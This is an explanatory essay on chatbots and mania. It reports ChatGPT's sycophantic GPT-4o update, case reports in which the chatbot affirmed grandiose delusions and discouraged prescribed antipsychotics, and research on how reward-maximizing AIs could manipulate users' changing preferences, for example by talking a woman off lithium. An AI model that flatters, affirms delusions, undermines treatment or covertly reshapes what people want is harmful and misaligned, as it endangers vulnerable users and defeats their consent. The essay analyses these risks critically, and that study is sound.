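Someone who is manic, or who has just stopped taking lithium, can now tell a chatbot about it at any hour and get a reply within seconds. Most of the published evidence on these replies concerns OpenAI's ChatGPT, and much of it concerns one model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026.

### An update that praised too much

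OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later because the new version flattered users and agreed with nearly anything they wrote, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. One user reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking their medication. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, a BBC report by Gerken, quotes from the reply: "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode mentions ChatGPT praising a user who had stopped medication and heard radio signals through the walls.

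These are users' own accounts, and OpenAI declined to comment on the Reddit one. Gerken doesn't say what the medication was. Some users were also testing the chatbot that week with absurd stories, such as diverting a trolley to save a toaster instead of several animals, so the radio signals may have been invented too. But OpenAI accepted the general complaint, saying that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

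OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to its training. In one stage, the model writes replies to prompts and becomes more likely to write the kinds that score well on several reward signals. These signals cover such things as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

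Suppose a user writes, "I've stopped my lithium and I feel wonderful." In this example, with invented numbers, the main signal gives a congratulatory reply 2 points and a careful one 8, while users' ratings give them 9 and 3. If ratings make up a tenth of the total weight, the careful reply scores higher, 7.5 to 2.7. If they make up six-tenths, the congratulatory reply scores higher, 6.2 to 5.0.

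Before OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update, a few of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with a hypomanic user who enjoys the praise now and regrets the consequences months later, though some people never regret their highs.

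### How many users show signs of mania

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week, and about 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. In June 2026, Shah and Morrin's *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* still relied on this October 2025 estimate, putting the weekly number at 560,000 people.

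OpenAI produced the figure by writing detailed guides to what worrying conversations look like, having clinicians review the guides, and using them to detect such conversations in real use. It warns that because the signs are so rare, small changes in method could alter the figure a lot, and that it had to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

Without published error rates, the true share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania could be well below or above 0.07%. If the true number were 500 in a million, a system that caught 400 of them and wrongly flagged 300 others would flag 0.07% of users. If it were 2,000 in a million, a system that caught 700 of them and wrongly flagged nobody would flag the same share.

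The estimate also combines psychosis with mania, so it doesn't show how many users were manic. It would probably not include a woman with mild hypomania who asks for help with her novel.

### Published cases

Shah and Morrin's case is the best documented, because their patient gave them the transcript of a long conversation with GPT-4o. He was in his thirties, with no psychiatric history, and came to an English emergency department after a week of euphoria and racing thoughts, having slept about five hours over six nights. His symptoms began after he took about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol.

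ChatGPT sensibly advised one user to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it also suggested that he might be at the frontier of human consciousness and offered him branding advice for his revelations. When he asked what mania was, it replied that "Mania usually comes with a loss of insight" and presented his question as a good sign. This is poor reasoning, since the manic inpatients whom Martin and colleagues interviewed also knew the warning signs and still denied being manic.

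Doctors in the emergency department prescribed olanzapine. ChatGPT discouraged it and recommended supplements, and the man cited its advice when he declined the drug. His doctors judged that he lacked capacity to consent to admission and detained him. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Shah and Morrin acknowledge that the ban limited his right to receive information, but defend it because he lacked capacity to decide about using the chatbot and the ban was temporary and under review.

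Some weeks later he was a voluntary patient in a private hospital, still hypomanic, and again did not take his olanzapine. This time his doctors found that he had capacity, so they stopped the drug, and he recovered over the next few weeks without it. His second refusal came after the restriction on ChatGPT began, so he may well have objected to olanzapine for reasons that didn't depend on the chatbot.

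In a Danish case from 2025, a student in his twenties with no history of mental illness became manic over about eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use while finishing his master's thesis. He came to believe that he had a way of predicting the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported this belief, and continued to do so when he resumed the conversation in hospital. He never took the olanzapine he was prescribed, and seven months after leaving hospital he was well and in full-time work. Drugs can't explain his mania, but several relatives were seriously ill at the time, and stress can also bring on mania.

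In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with total insomnia, pressured speech and grandiose delusions. Her parents found thousands of messages she had sent to a chatbot, whose replies had suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a mild fever and fluctuating confusion, which can point to a physical illness, and her doctors tested her extensively.

Reports of chatbots encouraging people to stop psychiatric drugs come mostly from the press. Psychiatric Times (2025) mentions a woman with severe mental illness whom ChatGPT persuaded that her diagnosis was wrong and she should stop her medication. Most patients' stated reasons for stopping treatment are different, but a patient who already doubts her diagnosis could easily get a sycophantic chatbot to agree.

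### A search of Danish medical records

Researchers in Aarhus searched a whole region's psychiatric records, covering nearly 54,000 patients, for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings. According to PsyPost, they found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, settled their disagreements by discussion, and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. Delusions worsened in eleven of them. Aarhus University's *New research* also reports signs of worsened mania, but doesn't give a number.

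That is 0.07% of the patients, which matches OpenAI's figure but measures something different. The true number in Denmark is probably higher, because staff rarely record a patient's chatbot use unless someone mentions it. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the research, thinks that growing awareness among staff explains part of the rise in such notes. Some patients also used chatbots in ways that may have helped, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

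### Tests of the replies

In 2025 a Danish psychiatrist opened a new ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least hypomanic. ChatGPT matched his excitement, helped him write a flirtatious message to a waitress to start an affair, and pitched a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. When he revealed what he was doing, it described the dangers accurately. It could evidently recognize the pattern when asked, but had not acted on this earlier in the conversation. This was a single conversation, though, and he wanted to show that there was a problem.

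Shah and Morrin's patient put the same prompt into a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor or another healthcare professional.

The largest tests are OpenAI's own. In October 2025 the company reported three results for an updated version of its GPT-5 model in difficult mental health conversations:

| Method | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scoring of over 1,000 difficult conversations | Previous GPT-5 | 92% of replies as OpenAI wanted, up from 27% |
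| Clinicians' ratings (677 cases) | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired replies |
| Estimate from recent real use | Previous GPT-5 | 65% fewer undesired replies |

These results suggest a large improvement, but OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and did the scoring, except where clinicians rated the replies. The 39% could mean a fall from 50% to about 30% or from 10% to about 6%, which would matter very differently to users. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of ratings across OpenAI's three areas of testing, so even a perfect score would not mean that most psychiatrists approved of every reply. None of the results is for mania alone, and all are almost a year old.

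### What the evidence shows about cause

A chatbot could start a mania, worsen one that has already begun, or persuade someone to refuse treatment for it. The evidence is best for the third, since Shah and Morrin's case includes a transcript of the advice and the patient said it had influenced him. They think drugs were the more likely cause of his mania and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that evidence of this kind can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

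Mania makes people talk more and sleep less, so someone who is becoming manic may write to a chatbot all night because no friend is awake. Heavy use can therefore be a symptom of mania as well as a cause. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, so some of them will have a first manic episode during a period of heavy use by coincidence.

OpenAI could test this better than anyone else, because it already tries new versions of its models on some users before releasing them to everyone. If it randomly assigned a million users to each of two versions, it could expect to flag about 700 in each group in an ordinary week. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 75, so if the more flattering version raised the number flagged by a fifth, the extra 140 would probably not be due to chance. Even this would not be conclusive, because a flattering chatbot might only encourage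 people who were already manic to write more.

### Lawsuits

On 1 July 2026 Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*, Lines says that his conversations with GPT-4o in 2025 turned a manic episode into weeks of delusion and ended in a suicide attempt. He alleges that he repeatedly told ChatGPT he was taking medication for bipolar disorder, and that it still supported his belief that he was Jesus Christ and later claimed to be divine itself.

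He wants damages and a court order that would make ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm automatically and stop OpenAI marketing its products without proper safety warnings. OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and that it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people towards help. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, still described the claims as allegations at the end of July, and they have not been tested at trial.

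Lines also complains that OpenAI made no changes for users with mental illness. Such changes would be hard to make well. If ChatGPT treated every disclosed diagnosis as a warning sign, it might question the ordinary good moods of people with bipolar disorder, as the relatives of the woman in the Yale study questioned hers.

CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes another case, in which ChatGPT allegedly broke California law by advising a man on his mental health treatment. If a court accepted that argument, it would be directly relevant to advice about stopping medication, whether or not the user was manic.

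### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behavior in a document called the Model Spec. In an October 2025 update, it said that models should "respond safely and empathetically to potential signs of delusion or mania" and "avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that potentially relate to mental or emotional distress". It also said that models should support users' relationships with other people and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI discourages sycophancy.

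These rules restrict what the chatbot may agree with, but the user is free to ignore what it says. For example, it should not tell a man who thinks he has created a parallel universe that he is right. OpenAI overrides a user's choice more directly when it moves some sensitive conversations from the model the person picked to one the company considers safer. It also reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, but those reminders are much easier to dismiss.

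The rules are clearest when a user is frightened. OpenAI's published example is a reply to someone who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply firmly denies this, suggests ways to calm down and encourages him to talk to a professional or a friend. He has asked for help, so contradicting him serves what he wants. OpenAI gives no example of a reply to someone who is manic and happy and may want the conversation to continue unchanged.

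How the October goals apply to stopping medication is even less clear, because none of them mentions it. The rule against sycophancy counts against congratulating someone who has stopped lithium, but it doesn't require the model to tell her to start again. If she says that she misses her highs and accepts the risk of another depression, she has expressed no ungrounded belief. The model could still explain the danger of stopping suddenly and the case for tapering the dose with a doctor's help, without praising her decision or treating it as a symptom.

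## Could an AI that promotes happiness justify suppressing moods people value?

A chatbot can only encourage or discourage a woman who has stopped taking lithium, but philosophers and AI researchers have also considered far more powerful systems whose purpose would be to make people happy. If such an AI counted only how good people felt, it would have a reason to make them hypomanic. Its designers would presumably want to prevent that, and the obvious rule is that hypomania is bad for people even if they enjoy it. But that rule would also seem to let the AI end a hypomania that had begun on its own, and perhaps other strong pleasures.

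Designers could solve part of this puzzle simply by forbidding the AI to change anyone's mood without that person's consent. That would stop it from making a calm woman high or bringing a high woman down, without calling any pleasure bad. The rule works less well when someone asks for a high, as the man in Tübingen asked for more voltage, or when the AI has talked someone into consenting.

### An AI that stimulates people's brains

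In the best-known version of the worry, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) points out in *Superintelligence* that computer languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it all the way down to mathematical operations and the contents of memory. In IEET's summary of his examples, an AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces in a permanent grin. If its designers ruled out touching the face, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls the face. An AI told to make people happy might put electrodes in their pleasure centres and keep them on a permanent "bliss loop". Bostrom expects that the AI might well know its programmers hadn't meant this, but would do it anyway because its goal would be to make people happy, whatever the programmers had meant.

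The problem of definition has eased since 2014, because current language models learn how people use the word "happy" from enormous amounts of text. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on the book, argued that an AI that can understand "make ten paperclips" should also understand an instruction not to disturb the world while doing it. By the same reasoning, an AI that understood happiness well enough to cause it could understand "but ask people first". That seems right, but training might still not make the AI follow the instruction. OpenAI's sycophantic update, for example, went wrong because of what its training rewarded, and probably not because the model couldn't recognize flattery.

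### Elevated mood as a model for a better life

*The Hedonistic Imperative*, a 1995 manifesto by the British philosopher David Pearce published on HedWeb, favours engineered happiness. Pearce wants biotechnology to eliminate suffering from all sentient life, and he cites mania as evidence that human brains can already sustain long euphoria. He calls drugs such as lithium "toxic" and complains that they lower elevated moods to "duller but 'normal' levels". He thinks that by the standards of our descendants, "it is the rest of us who are chronically unwell."

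Pearce hopes people will one day combine the energy and optimism of a high with calm and stability. He doesn't want everyone to be manic, and he admits that mania can spin out of control or be thoroughly unpleasant, and that lasting mania without depression is very rare. *David Pearce*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his phrase "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", meaning that moods would still respond to events, but within a much happier range. Gruber's complaint about joy that persists through a funeral would apply less to such moods than to mania. Pearce regards permanent brain stimulation as a legitimate choice, but only one of many.

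An introduction to David Pearce's essays on HedWeb describes the abolition of suffering as his overriding goal and everything beyond it as "frosting on the cake". By those priorities, a woman with bipolar II needs help with her depressions first, and treating her hypomanias is less urgent. A doctor who prescribes lamotrigine and monitors the highs takes much the same approach.

In *Hypomania and the Hedonistic Imperative* (2015), Gareth John, who has bipolar disorder, thinks research on hypomania might be a useful starting point for Pearce's project, although he found no studies that treated mania as a positive condition. He says he would unequivocally discard his depressions. He is less sure about his hypomanias, which bring him creativity and euphoria, and he would like to control how long and how intense they are. He also reports three past marriages, a lost job and ten suicide attempts,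 one of them that year. He is only one person, but the button surveys never asked whether people would remove only their depressions, and his is a rare answer to that question.

Bostrom and Pearce were once allies who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. An earlier text on Bostrom's website, *What is Transhumanism?*, lists lifelong well-being through recalibrated pleasure centres among strange but perhaps wonderful possibilities. The text is consistent with his later warning if what matters is who does the recalibrating and whether anyone asked for it.

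### If the aim is pleasure

Neither Bostrom nor Pearce says what an AI should do about a woman who refuses lithium, so the answer has to be inferred from their premises. An AI that maximized pleasure would compare her year with and without treatment, and support her refusal if the highs outweighed the depressions. It would give no weight to the refusal itself. If she would have more pleasure with treatment, the AI would try to get her back on lithium. It would also try to talk another woman out of taking lithium if she was content on it but would have had slightly more pleasure without it.

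An AI that could act directly on the brain would have little reason to induce hypomania, which is often irritable, usually ends within weeks and may come with depressions, because it could find a far more pleasant state. Bostrom suggests that such an AI might simulate the brain's reward circuitry without memory, perception or language, in which case no one would be left to have a preference about lithium. The reason to induce hypomania therefore applies mainly to a weaker AI, such as one that can only talk to people.

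Such an AI could also mistake eagerness for enjoyment. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an online essay against programming a superintelligence to maximize pleasure, describes evidence that the brain's systems for wanting and liking overlap but are separate. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, has more to do with wanting. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as anyone. Drugs that raise dopamine make people want more of the drug without making them like it more. Pearce says that mania, very crudely, involves raised dopamine. If both sources are right, part of a manic high may be wanting rather than liking, and an AI that measured pleasure by how keenly people pursue things would overestimate how pleasant the high is. This is speculation, because neither source includes measurements of pleasure in people who were manic.

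The essay also adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Scientists offer to connect someone to a machine that gives maximal pleasure for the rest of a very long life, and then send the machine into deep space. According to the essay, most people decline, which shows that they want more than pleasure. One commenter replied that people don't reliably predict what they would do, and that the streets would be empty if such a machine were easy to get.

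Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports a British poll in which 72% of people said they would not take a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects, while 81% said the government should aim for the greatest happiness rather than the greatest wealth. If the same people answered both questions, at least 53% held both views. So an AI that put happiness drugs in the water supply could not claim that this is what people mean when they ask for more happiness.

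### If the aim is what people want

An AI that satisfied preferences would respect a person's refusal of lithium for as long as she kept refusing. If her wishes changed with her mood, the AI would have to decide which ones count, as her doctor does. A further problem is that the AI could influence her wishes much more than her doctor can.

Researchers usually model an AI as choosing actions that earn the highest total reward under one fixed function, which scores every action in every situation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead gives a person a different reward function for each "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. Each state's function can also score actions taken in other states, just as a woman in an ordinary mood has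 views about what should happen when she is high. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by all the reward functions the person might come to have.

In their example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if he sees them, he starts to believe them and wants more. Their numbers also fit a woman on lithium whose AI assistant can leave her alone each week or urge her to skip the drug. In this simplified example, urging her always makes her high by the following week, and leaving her alone always returns her to her ordinary mood.

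| Her mood when she rates the week | Left alone | Urged to skip lithium |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −100 |
| High | −100 | 100 |

If she starts in an ordinary mood and the AI leaves her alone for ten weeks, her ratings add up to 100. If it urges her every week to stop taking lithium, she rates the first week −100 and each of the other nine, when she is high, 100, for a total of 800. An AI that chose the higher total would therefore get her off lithium, although she hated the idea when it began. If it planned only two weeks ahead, it would leave her alone, because the total would be 20 if it did and 0 if it urged her to stop.

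Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims for an AI, and changing the aim changes the advice. These are the results for five of them over ten weeks:

| What the AI tries to do | If she starts in an ordinary mood | If she starts high |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the ratings she gives at the time | Urges her every week | Urges her every week |
| Maximize the ratings her final mood would give to all ten weeks | Urges her every week | Urges her every week |
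| Maximize the ratings her starting mood would give to all ten weeks | Leaves her alone | Urges her every week |
| Maximize this week's rating only | Leaves her alone | Urges her every week |
| Act only if every one of her moods prefers the result to being left alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |

Two of the other three aims tie the AI to how her wishes would have changed without it, and the third picks a single "correct" set of wishes in advance. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight aims either allow influence that people would object to or are so cautious that the AI may hardly do anything.

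The same numbers could describe the reverse case. Suppose she is hypomanic and off lithium, and the AI can leave her alone or urge her to take it. She resents the urging while she is high, but is glad of it once she is back in her ordinary mood. Only the labels in the table of ratings change, so the mathematics can't distinguish an AI that talks her into taking lithium from one that talks her out of it. Carroll and colleagues make this point with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI trainer nudges her to exercise. Diana's case has the same structure as Bob's, but many people would approve of the nudge. Carroll and colleagues don't discuss mania. The lithium example extends their argument to a harder case, because people disagree about which direction of influence is the good one.

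The most cautious aim also needs a definition of leaving someone alone. For most people, that means life without the AI. But the moods of a woman with bipolar disorder follow a different course on lithium than off it, and either could be the baseline. Supporting her refusal would count as interference if the AI used her life on lithium as the baseline, and encouraging her to take the drug would count if it used her untreated life.

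*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) proposes that an AI should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences and ignore illegitimate ones, which requires knowing why the preferences changed. This helps when someone has misread a question, but it helps less with Mr M. His doctors knew fairly well why his aims changed, but knowing that his unmedicated aims came from a mood disorder and his medicated ones depended on lithium doesn't show which aims were legitimate.

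Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also want AI developers to take responsibility for how their systems shape what people want. They separate short-term wants from goals, identity and values, much as Tiberius separates desires from values. They note that bioethics uses decision-making capacity to distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or pathology. In full mania, testing for capacity and testing for pathology usually give the same answer. In mild hypomania they can conflict, because the woman's wish to stay high may come from her disorder even though she has full capacity. An AI that went by capacity would have to respect her wish, while one that went by pathology could dismiss it.

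### If the aim is welfare

An AI could instead promote welfare more broadly, counting friendship, achievement and knowledge as well as pleasure. This avoids the bliss loop, because someone who lies in bed with an electrode running sees no friends and achieves nothing. For the woman who refuses lithium, the AI would have to weigh her enjoyment and her half-written novel against the likely depression, but lists such as Hooker's don't specify how much each good counts.

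Small errors in how an AI weighs human values could have large effects if the AI were powerful. IEET quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagines aliens that share nearly all human values but are much less prone to boredom. They might spend most of their resources replaying one perfect experience. An AI that gave slightly too little weight to excitement could make the opposite mistake and keep everybody calm, whereas a psychiatrist with the same bias would affect only her own patients.

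A more serious problem is that an AI built only to maximize welfare would act on its judgement about what is good for someone. A doctor can think Mr M. would be better off on lithium and still leave the decision to him, but the AI would start working to get him on lithium as soon as it was confident enough. Adding autonomy to its list of goods would help a little, but the other goods could still outweigh it. Designers would do better to make consent a limit on what the AI may do, rather than one of the goods it weighs. The AI could then leave a hypomanic woman alone without deciding whether her mood was bad for her.

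### The comparison with psychiatry

Psychiatrists already end moods that their patients value, so a designer might argue that an AI could do so on the same grounds. Nobody seems to have published a careful test of that argument, and what follows extrapolates from the ethics and law of treatment. Six things help to make it defensible to treat a pleasant mania:

- Treatment prevents harm beyond the feeling itself.
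- The patient asked for it beforehand, or approves of it afterwards.
- Nothing less restrictive would work.
- The doctor can reverse it.
- Someone independent reviews the decision.
- The patient can refuse as long as she has capacity.

Psychiatry doesn't always meet these conditions, as the English rules on detained patients show.

An AI might be good at noticing harm early, since it could see that someone was sending messages at four in the morning and spending heavily. Predicting whether a hypomanic episode will become mania is harder. Suppose one episode in 20 does, and the AI correctly flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the others. Among 1,000 episodes, it would flag 40 that became mania and 190 that didn't. If it suppressed every mood it flagged, it would prevent no mania in about five cases out of six. These figures are invented, and the AI would need to know how often hypomanic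 episodes really become mania, which is still unknown, before it could justify acting.

An AI has a wider choice of mild interventions than a doctor. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, a paper on self-binding directives, notes that the Sirens offered Ulysses "sublime pleasure and enlightenment". His ropes left him that pleasure and prevented only the harm. With a woman's agreement, an AI assistant could delay large payments for three days, hold back a letter of resignation or tell a chosen friend that she had stopped sleeping. A doctor can't do most of these things and often has to choose between prescribing a drug and waiting. If an AI can limit the damage while the mood continues, it has less justification for ending the mood.

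The person's own earlier request, made in a self-binding directive, is probably the best ground for anything stronger, but these directives depend on other people. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, a representative of the treatment team signs the directive along with the patient. Under the model in the paper that mentions the Sirens, a directive would take effect only if an assessment found that the patient had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, the paper on the Bipolar UK survey, identifies the main concern as how to be sure that capacity is impaired when treatment starts early. If one AI helped a patient write her directive, judged her capacity and then enforced the directive, nobody would be able to catch its mistakes. An AI could watch for the warning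 signs she had listed, but a clinician should make the assessment.

Reversing what an AI does could be harder than stopping a drug, because a woman is unlikely to ask it to undo a change in what she wants. Carroll and colleagues prove that if such a change can't be reversed, and a person would on average be more satisfied after it than she could ever be without it, an AI that maximizes her total satisfaction over a long enough period will always bring it about. For example, a campaign of persuasion might take 100 points from her total satisfaction and then add one point every week, making up the loss in about two years. An AI that planned 30 years ahead would have a strong reason to start the campaign, even if she disliked it at the time.

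Independent review works in psychiatry partly because there are few enough cases to hear each one. If an AI restrained one in a hundred of the 560,000 ChatGPT users who may show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and all of them appealed, tribunals would face 5,600 hearings a week. Reviewers could instead check a sample of cases, which would probably reveal a bad policy but miss most individual errors.

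The right to refuse is the easiest condition for current chatbots to meet, since a user can close the app. But users can't refuse influence they don't notice, and a refusal would do little to stop an AI as powerful as the one Bostrom imagines.

An AI could probably justify carrying out a plan that someone made when well, if it used mild means and let a clinician judge her capacity. It would be much harder to justify ending her mood only because the AI had concluded that she was too happy.

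### When the AI shapes the wishes it cites

Later approval is the condition an AI could most easily fake. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling content and approving of what the AI did. An assistant could likewise lead someone to feel content about taking or refusing lithium, then cite that person's gratitude as justification.

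Psychiatrists face a similar charge. Pearce complains that patients will take their drugs more reliably "if the victim can be persuaded that euphoric well-being is pathological." Teaching patients about their illness is partly an attempt to change what they want, and it is part of the reason they later approve of treatment. But a patient who sees a doctor once a month also hears from relatives, friends and other patients. Someone who talks to an AI assistant every day, and relies on it to keep her diary and tell her what happened during her last high, may get most of her evidence about her illness from it.

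Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing a person's wishes with the ones she would have had without the AI, though they admit that this baseline is hard to establish. A rougher check would adapt the on/off method from brain stimulation. She could spend a month without the assistant, hear about life with and without lithium from people who have tried both, and then say what she wants. If she still wants the same thing, there is some reason to think the wish is her own. A wish she wrote down before she used the assistant would be better evidence. However, the AI's influence might outlast a month, and people who have used such assistants since childhood would have no earlier wishes to compare.

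Kanwal and Tran want people's preferences to remain "reflectively endorsed" and protected from manipulation. Both aims are sensible, but an AI can influence how people reflect, so their endorsement can't be the only test of whether it has manipulated them.

### Love, religious joy and chosen bliss

If an AI may end a mania because the joy is out of proportion to anything in the person's life, it may also end other moods that people value. People newly in love sleep badly, talk about one subject and overlook faults obvious to their friends. Religious converts may feel a joy that outsiders think has no basis. Allowing the AI to end only moods that lead to harm is only slightly better, because people in love sometimes leave a marriage and some converts give away their savings.

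A narrower rule would let an AI override a person's present wishes only if she has lost decision-making capacity and faces serious harm, or if she asked for this in advance. This rule gets most cases about right. It would rarely apply to people in love or religious believers, because they can nearly always understand and weigh what others tell them, and hardly any have asked to be stopped. If someone in love lost capacity and stopped eating, the rule would permit treatment, but few people would call that suppressing love.

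A woman might also ask an AI to stop her from going back to a violent former partner. It could block his messages without changing her feelings. If it could make her stop loving him, her request might not justify doing so, because that would change what she cares about as well as what she does. The same doubt applies to a directive for an AI to end every hypomania.

A simpler rule would forbid an AI to suppress any mood that someone values. But if an AI had put people on a bliss loop without their consent, they would presumably beg to stay on it, and the rule would forbid taking them off. We would therefore also need a rule against inducing moods without consent, and a remedy for cases where an AI had broken it. The natural remedy is to switch the stimulation off and ask people whether they want it back, as doctors did with the Dutch man who had Parkinson's disease. Some might say yes. If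 they still wanted it weeks later, when they understood what they would be giving up, there would have to be some other reason to refuse them.

One possible reason to stop people from stimulating their own reward systems is that they would stop looking after themselves. Rats with electrodes in their reward systems prefer stimulation to food, and a person who did the same could be treated on ordinary grounds of incapacity and harm, as Starson was when he stopped eating. Another possible reason is the effect on everyone else. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* warns that some ways of producing pleasure are strong enough to incapacitate people, as alcoholism already does, and that new ones might spread just by people learning how to do them. Governments could restrict such methods as they restrict drugs, without claiming that the pleasure is bad for the person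 who feels it.

*Wireheading Done Right* proposes a way to engineer bliss without the known pitfalls. If this worked, and blissful people went on eating, working and caring for their children, there would be hardly any harm. Anyone who still wanted an AI to suppress the bliss would have to argue that the bliss itself was bad for these people.
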